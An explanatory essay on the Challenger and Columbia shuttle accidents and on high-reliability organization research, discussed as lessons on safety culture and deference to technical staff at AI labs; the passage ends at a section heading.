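# The Challenger and Columbia Accidents as Warnings for AI Labs

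## Deference to expertise and why AI writers turned to NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing seven more. Before each accident, engineers had raised concerns about the problem that caused it, but NASA managers had not changed their plans.

Writers on AI safety cite these accidents as a warning to AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They fear that a lab racing its competitors will overrule its technical staff in the same way. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe Challenger in these terms, saying that engineers argued against the launch and lost. But their title borrows a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it for the process by which a group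 comes to accept departures from expected performance because no disaster has followed. They also say that the engineers and managers who authorized the launch "sincerely believed the launch was safe."

Those two descriptions lead to different remedies. If managers overruled experts who saw the danger, a lab should give its experts more power. If the experts had also come to accept the danger, giving them more power would have changed little, and a lab needs some check from outside the group. Organizational researchers call the first remedy deference to expertise, and AI writers had taken an interest in that research some years before the 2026 paper.

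### The Berkeley studies

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow, writing after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, soon joined by Karl Weick, looked instead for organizations that would be expected to have had disasters but hadn't. They eventually used the term high-reliability organization (HRO) for one that runs a hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents.

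Roberts's group studied three organizations: the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. Looking back after thirty years in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts writes that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use at first because both assume the researcher already knows roughly what is going on, so the group relied on intense case studies instead.

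Roberts acknowledges that scholars still disagree on what counts as an HRO, and that most studies begin with organizations the researchers already think are reliable, or ought to be. That selection makes it hard to tell whether the practices they find cause the good record, since a less lucky organization might have had the same ones. Anyone who draws on this work is therefore relying on detailed descriptions of a few successful organizations, with little systematic comparison.

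Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the findings into five principles, which they set out in the book *Managing the Unexpected*:

- Preoccupation with failure: people study every error and near miss, and a long quiet spell makes them more watchful.
- Reluctance to simplify: they keep several explanations of an odd event alive and want people of different backgrounds to argue about them.
- Sensitivity to operations: somebody is always watching what the system is actually doing right now.
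- Commitment to resilience: teams practice recovering from surprises that no plan foresaw.
- Deference to expertise: when trouble arises, decisions move to the people who know most about the problem, whatever their rank.

### Authority that moves and comes back

The fifth principle was originally called "underspecification of structures," according to Psych Safety, a website that summarizes safety research. The older name is clumsier but makes clear that the organization leaves partly open who will decide.

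Deference to expertise in high reliability organisations is only partial. In Roberts's account, decisions move to people with expertise during emergencies and high-tempo operations, while routine decisions stay with the hierarchy. *A Study Investigating How the Characteristics of High Reliability Organisations Can Be Measured in the Construction Industry in Australia* includes in its definition that the normal chain of command decides again once the emergency is over. According to Psych Safety's summary of *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a 1991 paper by La Porte and Paula Consolini, the same people switch between a routine mode that runs on rank, a high-tempo mode in which a lower-ranking specialist can direct a superior, and an emergency mode that follows a rehearsed script.

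The flight deck of an aircraft carrier shows how this works. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on long periods the researchers spent aboard two carriers, which they had expected to find run by the book, with formal orders and salutes. The ship has a steep formal hierarchy, but even a sailor of the lowest rank who sees something wrong as aircraft are landing may suspend flight operations at once without asking anyone, and in the proper circumstances has a duty to do so, because events on the deck can move too fast for an appeal up the chain of command. Superiors may later review the sailor's judgment and even criticize it, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right.

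In this example, the sailor gains the power to stop landings, but nobody on the deck gains the right to launch an aircraft against orders. The rule therefore favors caution, because the sailor does not have to prove that the next landing would end in a crash.

The deck crew also rely on many people to catch mistakes. Each landing aircraft catches a cable, and crews must set four engines for that aircraft's weight and speed. As others call out the settings, as many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship may be listening for anything that sounds wrong. The USS Enterprise reached its 250,000th such landing in April 1987, while Rochlin and colleagues were aboard. Those landings had required roughly a million individual settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft.

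Carriers were not reliable in every respect. Roberts thought that the navigation bridge, which was run more formally, would have benefited from the deck's rules. The researchers also described the Navy as a "can-do" organization, reluctant to admit until very late that it was not ready. On one ship they followed, the Navy had cut two weeks from the training period to save money, and the risks to crew and equipment visibly rose. So even one of the model cases was subject to production pressure, which is pressure from schedule, budget or competition that discourages delay.

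"Deference to expertise" means deferring to whoever is in a position to see a problem and knows enough to recognize it, regardless of seniority. On a flight deck, the person who stops the landings may be twenty years old and new to the ship. Sutcliffe's later work treats obedience to seniors as a hazard. *Learning When to Stop Momentum*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, lists five reasons why firefighting teams press on with a failing plan, including deference to authority when the leaders are not especially "in the know." In *Overcoming dysfunctional momentum*, Barton and Sutcliffe (2009) interviewed 28 people involved in fighting wildfires and found that early warning signs changed a course of action only when people voiced their concerns or went looking for other views.

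Deference to expertise also differs from a staff vote, which gives equal weight to everyone, including the many who know nothing about the matter at hand. The sailor on the deck doesn't need a majority to act. An AI lab whose employees voted on each release would not be following the principle, whatever the merits of voting. Rank still matters, and Rochlin and colleagues called it the lubricant that makes the informal processes work. Sutcliffe told AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, that reliability takes a combination of top-down and bottom-up approaches.

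### How the idea reached AI writing

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich came to HROs through Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* and its account of the USS Vincennes, according to AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), a later version of Dietterich's essay. The Vincennes, a cruiser with an autonomous defense system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake and killed everyone on board. The Navy afterwards adopted many HRO practices on its Aegis cruisers.

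In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) concluded that people and AI systems should together form a high-reliability organization, and that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot become one. He also concluded that the AI should watch the human team for overconfidence and complacency and have the power to halt operations.

Dietterich illustrates the second lesson with police in South Wales, who used face recognition at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but also had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought that a careful police force could manage this by having people check each alarm, but that an officer with a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, could not. Under the third lesson, a machine would have the sailor's right to stop the landings.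 Dietterich's examples concern organizations that use AI, such as navies and police forces. They hardly mention the companies that build it, and they do not mention the shuttle.

Later papers applied the idea more directly to AI developers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggested that theories of high-reliability organizations (HROs) might someday yield quantitative principles for delegating tasks to powerful AI systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommended HRO practices but said that the novel risks of AI accidents would require further measures.

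"High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies", a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety post, included a summary of the book *Managing the Unexpected* in its appendix. Someone later reposted the summary in the comments under a 2023 post, *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*. According to the summary, the Columbia disaster happened partly because NASA sorted glitches into "in-family" (known) and "out-of-family" (new), which let people treat the damage to the shuttle as routine tile maintenance. These readers thus encountered NASA as the counterexample, an organization that ran a hazardous technology without the habits of a high-reliability organization. The board that investigated Columbia had made a similar comparison in 2003. The commenter who reposted the summary warned that not all of it would apply to an AI research lab.

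The 2023 post concerns a plan in which a lab uses weaker AI systems to help make stronger ones safe, and decides at each step whether the next generation is safe to run. According to the post, the plan works only if an indefinite pause is a real possibility at each step, and if everyone with power in the lab, including engineers, regards being ready to stop as a main part of the job. The post used HRO research mostly to estimate how long such a culture takes to build. Its evidence is a report from Genesis Health System, an Iowa hospital group, whose rate of serious safety events fell over eight years of effort. This evidence is thin because the group was describing its own progress, and the post acknowledges that its author did not know exactly what the rate measured.

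One reader asked whether labs could copy the "stop work authority" of some industries, which lets any employee halt work that looks unsafe. This is almost the same as the flight deck rule, and the reply called it "definitely my dream" but several steps away. Another reader doubted that HROs were the right model, because a carrier crew operates a system that already exists while a lab builds new ones. This reader thought designers of computer chips and self-driving cars were a closer match, since they often keep a large separate team to find faults before release. A third thought that only outside regulation produces this kind of culture. More recently, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats deference to expertise as a reason to bring in outside critics.

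### The objection from the cockpit

Pilots may find the name "deference to expertise" alarming, because their training usually treats deference to the expert as a mistake. Airlines teach crew resource management, which trains flight crews in how to communicate and make decisions. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm's *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* traces it to a 1979 workshop sponsored by NASA. The early courses set out to correct captains who behaved like autocrats and juniors who did not assert themselves. Investigators had found both faults in the 1978 crash of a United Airlines flight, where the captain failed to accept input from the crew and the flight engineer did not press the point. If someone had told that flight engineer to defer to expertise, he would probably have taken that to mean he should trust the captain and keep quiet. A junior researcher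 at an AI lab could take the phrase the same way in front of a famous colleague.

The captain of the United aircraft had the rank, and probably the most experience, but not the knowledge that mattered at that moment. The aircraft ran out of fuel while the captain was occupied with a landing-gear problem, and tracking the fuel was the flight engineer's job. On the HRO principle, the captain should have yielded on that one point and kept command of everything else. Cockpit trainers and HRO researchers therefore recommend much the same behavior, and they disagree mainly about the word "expertise."

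Deference to expertise requires somebody to recognize, in time, who holds the relevant knowledge. That is fairly easy when the evidence is a fuel gauge, but harder when specialists disagree about a risk that none of them has seen play out, whereas rank is at least visible to everybody. Authority also moves to the experts only when people notice that the situation has stopped being routine, so if they have labeled a problem as routine, the hierarchy keeps the decision. Training people to speak up has limits. Helmreich and colleagues found that a small group of pilots rejected the training outright and that others' acceptance declined over the years, even with refresher courses. The researchers also judged crashes too rare for accident rates to show whether the training prevents them.

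The hardest case is when the people with the relevant knowledge are at ease with the danger. A commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post described a laboratory where the commenter's wife had worked, which handled the COVID virus. The staff held advanced degrees and had passed a month-long safety course, but when their protective suits signaled that a filter or battery needed replacing, they put it off. The commenter's explanation was that nothing bad had happened before. The anecdote is secondhand, but it describes normalization of deviance among experts. A right to stop work would not have helped in that laboratory, because the people who held the right would have seen no reason to use it.

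## Challenger: the O-ring warnings and the decision to launch

Two solid-fuel booster rockets lifted the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, made each booster in sections, which crews in Florida stacked. After the accident, President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the loss of Challenger to a joint between two sections of the right-hand booster. Hot gas leaked through the joint and breached the shuttle's fuel tank.

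### Why cold mattered

Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around every joint, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning propellant. At ignition, the rising pressure was meant to push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts and seal it. The secondary ring was a backup.

The same pressure bent the metal and widened the gap to its full width in about six-tenths of a second, so the rings had to seal almost at once. Warm rubber springs back and follows the metal, but cold rubber stays squashed. When Thiokol tested this in 1985, a ring at 100°F never lost contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

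The coldest joint on any earlier flight was 53°F. On the morning Challenger launched, the air was 36°F, and the Rogers Commission estimated that the coldest part of the failed joint was about 28°F. Cold was probably not the only cause. The joint fitted very tightly, which made it harder for gas to get behind the O-ring and press it into place, and rainwater may have frozen inside the joint.

### What the engineers had accepted

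The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. But after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. A year later Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in Alabama that managed the boosters, formally accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had bent, but many people at Marshall and Thiokol went on treating it as a backup.

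When erosion appeared again in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber and showed in the laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. NASA kept flying with that margin of about 5%.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, became more worried after a flight on January 24, 1985, when the joints were at 53°F. Gas had blown past two primary rings before they sealed, and the grease behind them was black "just like coal." Thiokol told Marshall the next month that low temperature made this "blow-by" more likely. According to the Rogers Commission, it also concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable."

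That June, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring had eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, placed a launch constraint on the problem, which formally required someone to address it before each flight. He then waived the constraint for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

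On July 31 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that the company had been wrong to accept flying "without fear of failure." If the same thing happened in one of the joints between sections, he wrote, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and the crew could die. He asked for a dedicated team to solve the problem but did not ask to halt flights.

Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed NASA headquarters on August 19. They called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical" but advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed their leak checks. Thiokol set up a team, which soon complained of obstruction. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager who worked with it, began his October report with "HELP!" He had come to believe that the company should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. He later said that he had, "unfortunately,"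 not voiced this view "to the right people."

In December Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project, asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the team had not finished its work. Brian Russell, the engineer who wrote the reasons for closing it, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it."

### The night of January 27

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that temperatures at the Kennedy Space Center might fall to 18°F overnight. Ebeling called McDonald, the company's senior representative there. McDonald asked the engineers to recommend a minimum launch temperature and told them this should be an engineering decision, not a management one. The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida.

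Boisjoly presented a chart unchanged from the August briefing at headquarters. He told the Rogers Commission that the chart justified continuing to fly on the grounds that the secondary ring could still seal during the first 170 milliseconds. He now argued that cold might slow the primary ring so much that this window would close before anyone knew whether the primary ring had sealed. Asked to quantify the danger, Boisjoly said he couldn't and knew only that colder was "away from goodness."

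Someone pointed out that an October 1985 flight, with joints at 75°F, had also had blow-by. Boisjoly replied that he had inspected the hardware from both flights, and that the cold flight had left far more soot and the soot was blacker. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. NASA's launch rules set a limit for air temperature (31°F, according to Mulloy's testimony to the Rogers Commission) but not for joint temperature. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch. He later acknowledged that he might have said the rule could mean waiting until April.

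Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president who normally gave NASA the company's recommendation, at first backed the engineers. He then asked for five minutes off the line. It is unclear whether NASA had requested the break. McDonald first told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol "was directed to reassess" the data, but Mulloy denied it, and McDonald later said he could not fully recall.

The discussion, planned for five minutes, lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, said a management decision was necessary. Arnold Thompson, an engineer who shared Boisjoly's view, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint for them again. Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. Both men stopped when they felt nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favor of launching, but only he and Thompson kept arguing hard against it.

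Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision. They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he thought managers had the right to decide once they had heard him, and that he had done all he could.

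Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing. McDonald refused to sign it, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. Newspapers later reported that McDonald's boss had overruled him, but McDonald denied this to the Rogers Commission. He testified that he had chosen not to sign because the decision belonged to the engineers in Utah who understood the problem best. He also admitted that he had never said outright during the call that he opposed the launch. Some listeners had even taken his remark about the secondary ring as support for launching. He pressed Mulloy and Reinartz to cancel only after the call, citing the cold O-rings, the ice on the pad and a storm that was driving the booster recovery ships toward shore.

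McDonald, Boisjoly and Lund all described a reversal in the burden of proof. At earlier reviews, Thiokol had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. At this one, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Thiokol could not prove it, because no joint had yet failed in flight. Something similar happened the next morning with Rockwell, which built the orbiter. Its managers said they could not assure NASA that ice from the pad would do no harm, and NASA went ahead with the launch.

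The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument. Reinartz decided not to report it to his superiors, although his deputy had suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program. Soon after the teleconference, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich about ice and the recovery ships, including the likely loss of parachutes and other hardware worth about a million dollars, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the O-ring issue resolved and a matter for his own level.

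Neither Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, nor Gene Thomas, the launch director, knew of Thiokol's objections. Thomas told the Rogers Commission that they would not have launched if they had known. McDonald had been "absolutely positive" that the concerns had gone up the chain of command.

### What the flight record showed

During the teleconference, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights that had suffered O-ring damage. These temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. When the Rogers Commission later included the flights without damage, it found that all four flights with joints at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between sections, compared with only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

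If temperature had made no difference, the seven damaged flights would have been a random draw from the 24. The chance that such a draw includes the four coldest flights is 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300. The result depends on what one counts, as the table shows.

| Flights and joints counted | Flights with damage | Chance that all four cold flights have damage |
|---|---|---|
| All flights, joints between sections | 7 of 24 | 1 in 304 |
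| The same, leaving out a flight whose boosters sank | 7 of 23 | 1 in 253 |
| Only flights after NASA raised the leak-check pressure | 6 of 15 | 1 in 91 |
| Joints between sections and nozzle joints, without the sunken boosters | 14 of 23 | 1 in 9 |

The third row matters because the leak check could blow holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. NASA raised the pressure of the check in early 1984, and all four cold flights came after that, so the test could have caused part of the apparent effect of cold. Allowing for this weakens the pattern but does not remove it. The pattern nearly disappears when nozzle joints are also counted, because they were often damaged in warm weather.

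All these figures overstate the evidence for a temperature effect, because the Commission drew its line at about 65°F after seeing where the damage fell. Someone who can choose the line and the kind of damage will find striking patterns in random data more often than 1 time in 300. The figures also cover only damage, and none of the damaged joints had failed, so nobody could use them to calculate the odds of failure at 28°F, some 25 degrees below anything NASA had flown.

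Edward Tufte, a statistician known for his work on graphics, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but failed to display the evidence for it. None of their charts plotted O-ring damage against temperature for every flight. Tufte drew one that did and marked the launch-day forecast, which was far colder than any previous launch. He thought this chart would have made the danger clear.

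In *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), Boisjoly, Wade Robison and two co-authors replied that Tufte credited the engineers with data they did not have that evening, and that his chart mixed O-ring temperatures for past flights with an air temperature for Challenger. They also objected to his single index of damage because it combined erosion with blow-by, and blow-by was the engineers' concern.

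The flight record supports this last point. Only two flights had blow-by in the joints between sections, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F, so a chart of blow-by alone would have looked much like the evidence that failed to persuade Marshall. Tufte was right, though, that nobody had looked at the whole record. The Commission faulted both NASA and Thiokol for this. Thiokol had had a year after the cold flight to examine the record.

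### Vaughan's account

Diane Vaughan, whose term "normalization of deviance" AI writers later borrowed, concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the people involved in the launch had followed NASA's rules and believed they were flying safely. She had begun her research expecting to find misconduct. A common explanation of the accident was that managers under pressure had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Vaughan called this the "amoral calculator" theory, meaning that managers weigh what they would gain and lose by breaking a rule and then break it. She rejected it after years of studying documents and interviews.

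Her alternative has three parts. The first is normalization of deviance, which she found in a sequence that engineers and managers repeated from flight to flight. They noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, analyzed it, declared the risk acceptable and flew again. Each safe return then became evidence for the next decision to fly. The O-ring erosion of February 1984 went through these steps, and Thiokol's engineers supplied the calculation used to declare the risk acceptable. On January 27 the engineers were therefore asking Marshall to distrust a case for flying that they had helped to write. Retellings that set wise engineers against reckless managers usually leave this out.

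Vaughan argues that production pressure worked mostly through habit. Over years of tight budgets and schedules, everyone at NASA had learned to treat flying with known flaws as ordinary engineering, so nobody needed to order a shortcut the night before the launch. Engineers were also expected to support their arguments with numbers. Boisjoly's observation that the soot was blacker on the cold flight was sound, but it was a weak argument by the standards he and his colleagues normally applied to one another.

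Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way division of labor and hierarchy kept risk information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. After the cold flight of January 1985, for instance, Marshall's project office received an 18-page analysis that named temperature as a concern. The top-level review received only a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

Diane Vaughan's claim that no rule was broken is stronger for the launch decision than for the months before it. The air was above the 31°F limit, and Thiokol had approved the launch in writing. But NASA required managers to report launch constraints to the program office, and the Rogers Commission found that Marshall had not reported the constraint Mulloy imposed in 1985.

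The Commission judged the managers more harshly, concluding that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer." The "management hat" and the remark about April fit that reading, as does the telephone call in which Aldrich heard about parachutes but not about O-rings. Those facts show pressure and poor judgment, but not that anyone at Marshall or Thiokol expected the joint to fail. NASA had called off the launch a day earlier because of crosswinds, which suggests its managers were not willing to fly whatever the risk, and Hardy said in front of everyone that he would accept a delay if Thiokol insisted.

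Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette," in which each success made the next risk look smaller. The comparison fits their reasoning well, except that a roulette player knows the gun is loaded, while Mulloy and his colleagues thought they had measured a margin of safety.

Managers therefore overruled the experts on January 27, but not in August 1985. A rule of deference to expertise that gave Boisjoly and Thompson the last word on January 27 would have kept Challenger on the ground the next morning. The same rule would probably have changed nothing in August, because Thiokol's formal advice then was that the shuttle was safe to fly.

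## Columbia: the imagery requests and the investigation board's findings

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. Nobody noticed until engineers reviewed the launch films the next day. The foam had made a hole in the front edge of the wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered through the hole and the wing failed.

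Columbia's engineers had two weeks to make their case, compared with the one evening Thiokol's engineers had to argue against launching Challenger. They spent much of those two weeks trying to get the military, which could photograph spacecraft in orbit, to take a picture of the wing.

### How foam became an accepted risk

The tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen so cold that thick ice would have formed on bare metal, broken off at launch and damaged the orbiter. The foam prevented this, but it could break off too. The orbiter's heat shield was mostly fragile tiles, with panels of reinforced carbon along the front edges of the wings, so NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed dangerous debris. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris struck the orbiter on every flight anyway. After the first flight, in 1981, technicians had to replace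 more than 300 tiles.

Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the "bipod ramp," a hand-sculpted wedge where the front of the tank joined the orbiter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found that foam from this ramp had come off on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures to tell, about 10%. NASA had missed two of the seven until the CAIB asked it to look again.

After the first known loss of foam, in 1983, NASA classified it as an "in-flight anomaly," which obliged someone to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the tiles, but the paperwork did not mention any repair to the foam that had caused the damage. In 1992, after another loss, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while another wrote that foam was "not considered a flight or safety issue." NASA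 defined an accepted risk as a real threat that it could not eliminate but thought unlikely to recur, whereas a problem that was not a safety-of-flight issue posed no threat. People came to use the two terms almost interchangeably, and foam loss did not fit either definition.

In October 2002, a piece of bipod foam of about 240 cubic inches came off during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis and dented one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly. Managers declined, for the first time after a known bipod foam loss, and asked instead for a study, whose deadline slipped until after Columbia's flight. A launch review that month approved further flights, partly because foam had not caused serious damage in 112 flights. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated the chance of another such loss at 1%, about a tenth of the rate the CAIB later calculated.

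Linda Ham, who attended that review, chaired the mission management team during Columbia's flight. On January 21 she reread the argument for flying and told her boss, "Rationale was lousy then and still is." The CAIB concluded that she was thinking mainly about the next launch. If the argument proved unsound, that flight would have to wait, which could delay a space station module that NASA had promised to launch by February 19, 2004. Headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date.

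### Three requests for pictures

The first request came from the photo analysts who had spotted the strike. They had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in its climb, and none of their cameras had a clear view of the impact. On January 17 their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, to get pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale agreed to look into it. By that afternoon, before anyone had analyzed the strike, senior managers had indicated that the matter could wait until after the holiday weekend.

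Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to study the damage. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, co-led it with Pam Madera of United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations. NASA's procedures called for a formal "tiger team" under the shuttle managers in such cases, but nobody gave the group that status. It had a deadline, but no manager took responsibility for its work. On January 19 Rocha asked by e-mail whether anyone was arranging for the crew to inspect the wing, and got no answer.

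On January 21 Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager with staff on the Debris Assessment Team, asked Lambert Austin of NASA what it would take to get pictures. Austin called the Defense Department but said he was only gathering information. The team met that afternoon, and every member wanted pictures. Rocha then wrote to Paul Shack, the manager of the shuttle engineering office at Johnson Space Center. Rocha warned that without better images the team's answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible." He asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

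Such requests normally went through the mission's engineering support room to Ham's team. The engineers had had little contact with either, so they sent theirs through Rocha's own department. The CAIB found that this made the request look to shuttle managers like "a non-critical engineering desire."

The next morning, prompted by Page's request and a call from Austin, Hale asked a military representative to start planning for pictures. He had not cleared this with Ham. When Austin told her, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she had not known that it wanted pictures. According to somebody's notes from that day, she said that even if they saw something, "we couldn't do anything about it."

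Madera learned that managers would ask for pictures only if the need was "mandatory." The team could not show that it was, because it needed the pictures to prove serious damage. The burden of proof had moved to the people who were worried, as it had with Thiokol's engineers in 1986.

That day Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)," according to Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, a reprint of the CAIB's account. In it he mentioned NASA's posters that said "If it's not safe, say so." He printed the message and showed it to a colleague but did not send it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The following day Barbara Conte, of mission operations, offered to pursue the pictures through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought the program's managers would still have to agree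 and would not without definite data.

### The damage model and the tile expert

Ham and her colleagues consulted Calvin Schomburg, an engineer at Johnson whom they regarded as an authority on the heat shield. He wrote on January 21 that the strike "should not be a problem," and he also advised that pictures were unnecessary. Schomburg was an expert on tiles, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that he was not an expert on the carbon panels, which the foam might have hit, and that neither he nor the managers distinguished carefully between the two materials.

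Even Schomburg acknowledged in an e-mail on January 22 that a large enough piece of foam could cause the loss of the shuttle and crew if it hit one of 200 to 400 critical tiles, out of some 23,000 on the underside. But he expected only a shallow gouge, like those on earlier flights. The same day, Ham asked Austin whether NASA could say that foam was never dangerous. Austin answered "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas. The managers had these written warnings but relied on the more reassuring estimate.

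Asking a specialist in the carbon panels might not have changed the managers' minds. In an e-mail on January 17, Mike Stoner of United Space Alliance reported that the manager responsible for the panels also thought the piece was too small to pose a serious threat. This was a quick opinion, passed on secondhand on the day engineers discovered the strike, but it suggests that confidence in the panels extended beyond managers and a tile expert speaking outside his field.

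The Debris Assessment Team based its own confidence on a formula called Crater, which estimates how deep a piece of debris will cut into a tile. For debris of a given shape, the predicted depth grows in proportion to thickness and also rises with speed and density. Boeing and NASA had tested the formula on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia measured about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the largest volume tested. It was also about 6 inches thick, while the formula had been tested only up to 2 inches.

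The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it here. Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile that might have stopped the foam. Both points were true, but a formula that overestimates the damage from a piece the size of a finger may not do so for one the size of a suitcase.

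The team also discounted a prediction of damage to the carbon panels. A formula based on tests with ice predicted that debris would penetrate the panels at angles above 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. Foam is less dense than ice, so the engineers judged that the panel would survive, although some were uneasy about extrapolating that far from the data. They did no further analysis of the panels.

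On January 24 so many engineers came to hear the team's findings that some had to stand in the hallway. The team stressed that its analysis was uncertain but concluded that it did not show a safety-of-flight issue. Don McCormack, who ran the mission's engineering support room, summarized the findings for Ham's team an hour later, without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty," but Ham asked mainly whether the damage would mean anything more than repairs after landing. The official minutes left out the foam strike.

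Rocha grew more comfortable after Boeing's analysts told him on January 26 that they were confident in their work. The next day he and several other engineers told a manager at Johnson that they agreed there was no safety-of-flight issue. Most of the structural engineers at Johnson still wanted the pictures.

Columbia's managers overruled the engineers' request for images, but not their conclusion about the danger. NASA might have discovered the hole if it had let the Debris Assessment Team order its own pictures. Giving the team the final word on whether Columbia was safe to land would probably not have changed the decision to reenter as planned.

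### Whether anyone could have saved the crew

After the accident, the CAIB asked NASA to work out what it could have done if it had known about the hole. NASA's engineers considered having spacewalking astronauts stuff the hole with scraps of metal and hold them in place with a bag of water that would freeze. They rated this repair "high risk" because nobody could verify that the patch would survive re-entry.

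A rescue looked more promising. If Columbia's crew had rested more, the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from their air could have lasted until February 15. Technicians working around the clock could have had Atlantis ready to launch by February 10 without skipping any necessary tests. Four astronauts would have flown Atlantis up and brought Columbia's seven crew members across by spacewalk. The CAIB called this plan "challenging but feasible," though everything would have had to go right. NASA would also have had to launch Atlantis with the same foam problem.

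The CAIB thought a rescue was conceivable if NASA had confirmed the damage before the seventh day of the flight, January 22. NASA cancelled the request for pictures that same day. Rocha's e-mail, sent the previous afternoon, left almost no time, so Page's request on January 17 was the better chance. Neither request would have guaranteed a rescue. But no one had tested Ham's belief that nothing could be done, and it discouraged people from checking whether a rescue was possible.

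### The board's remedy

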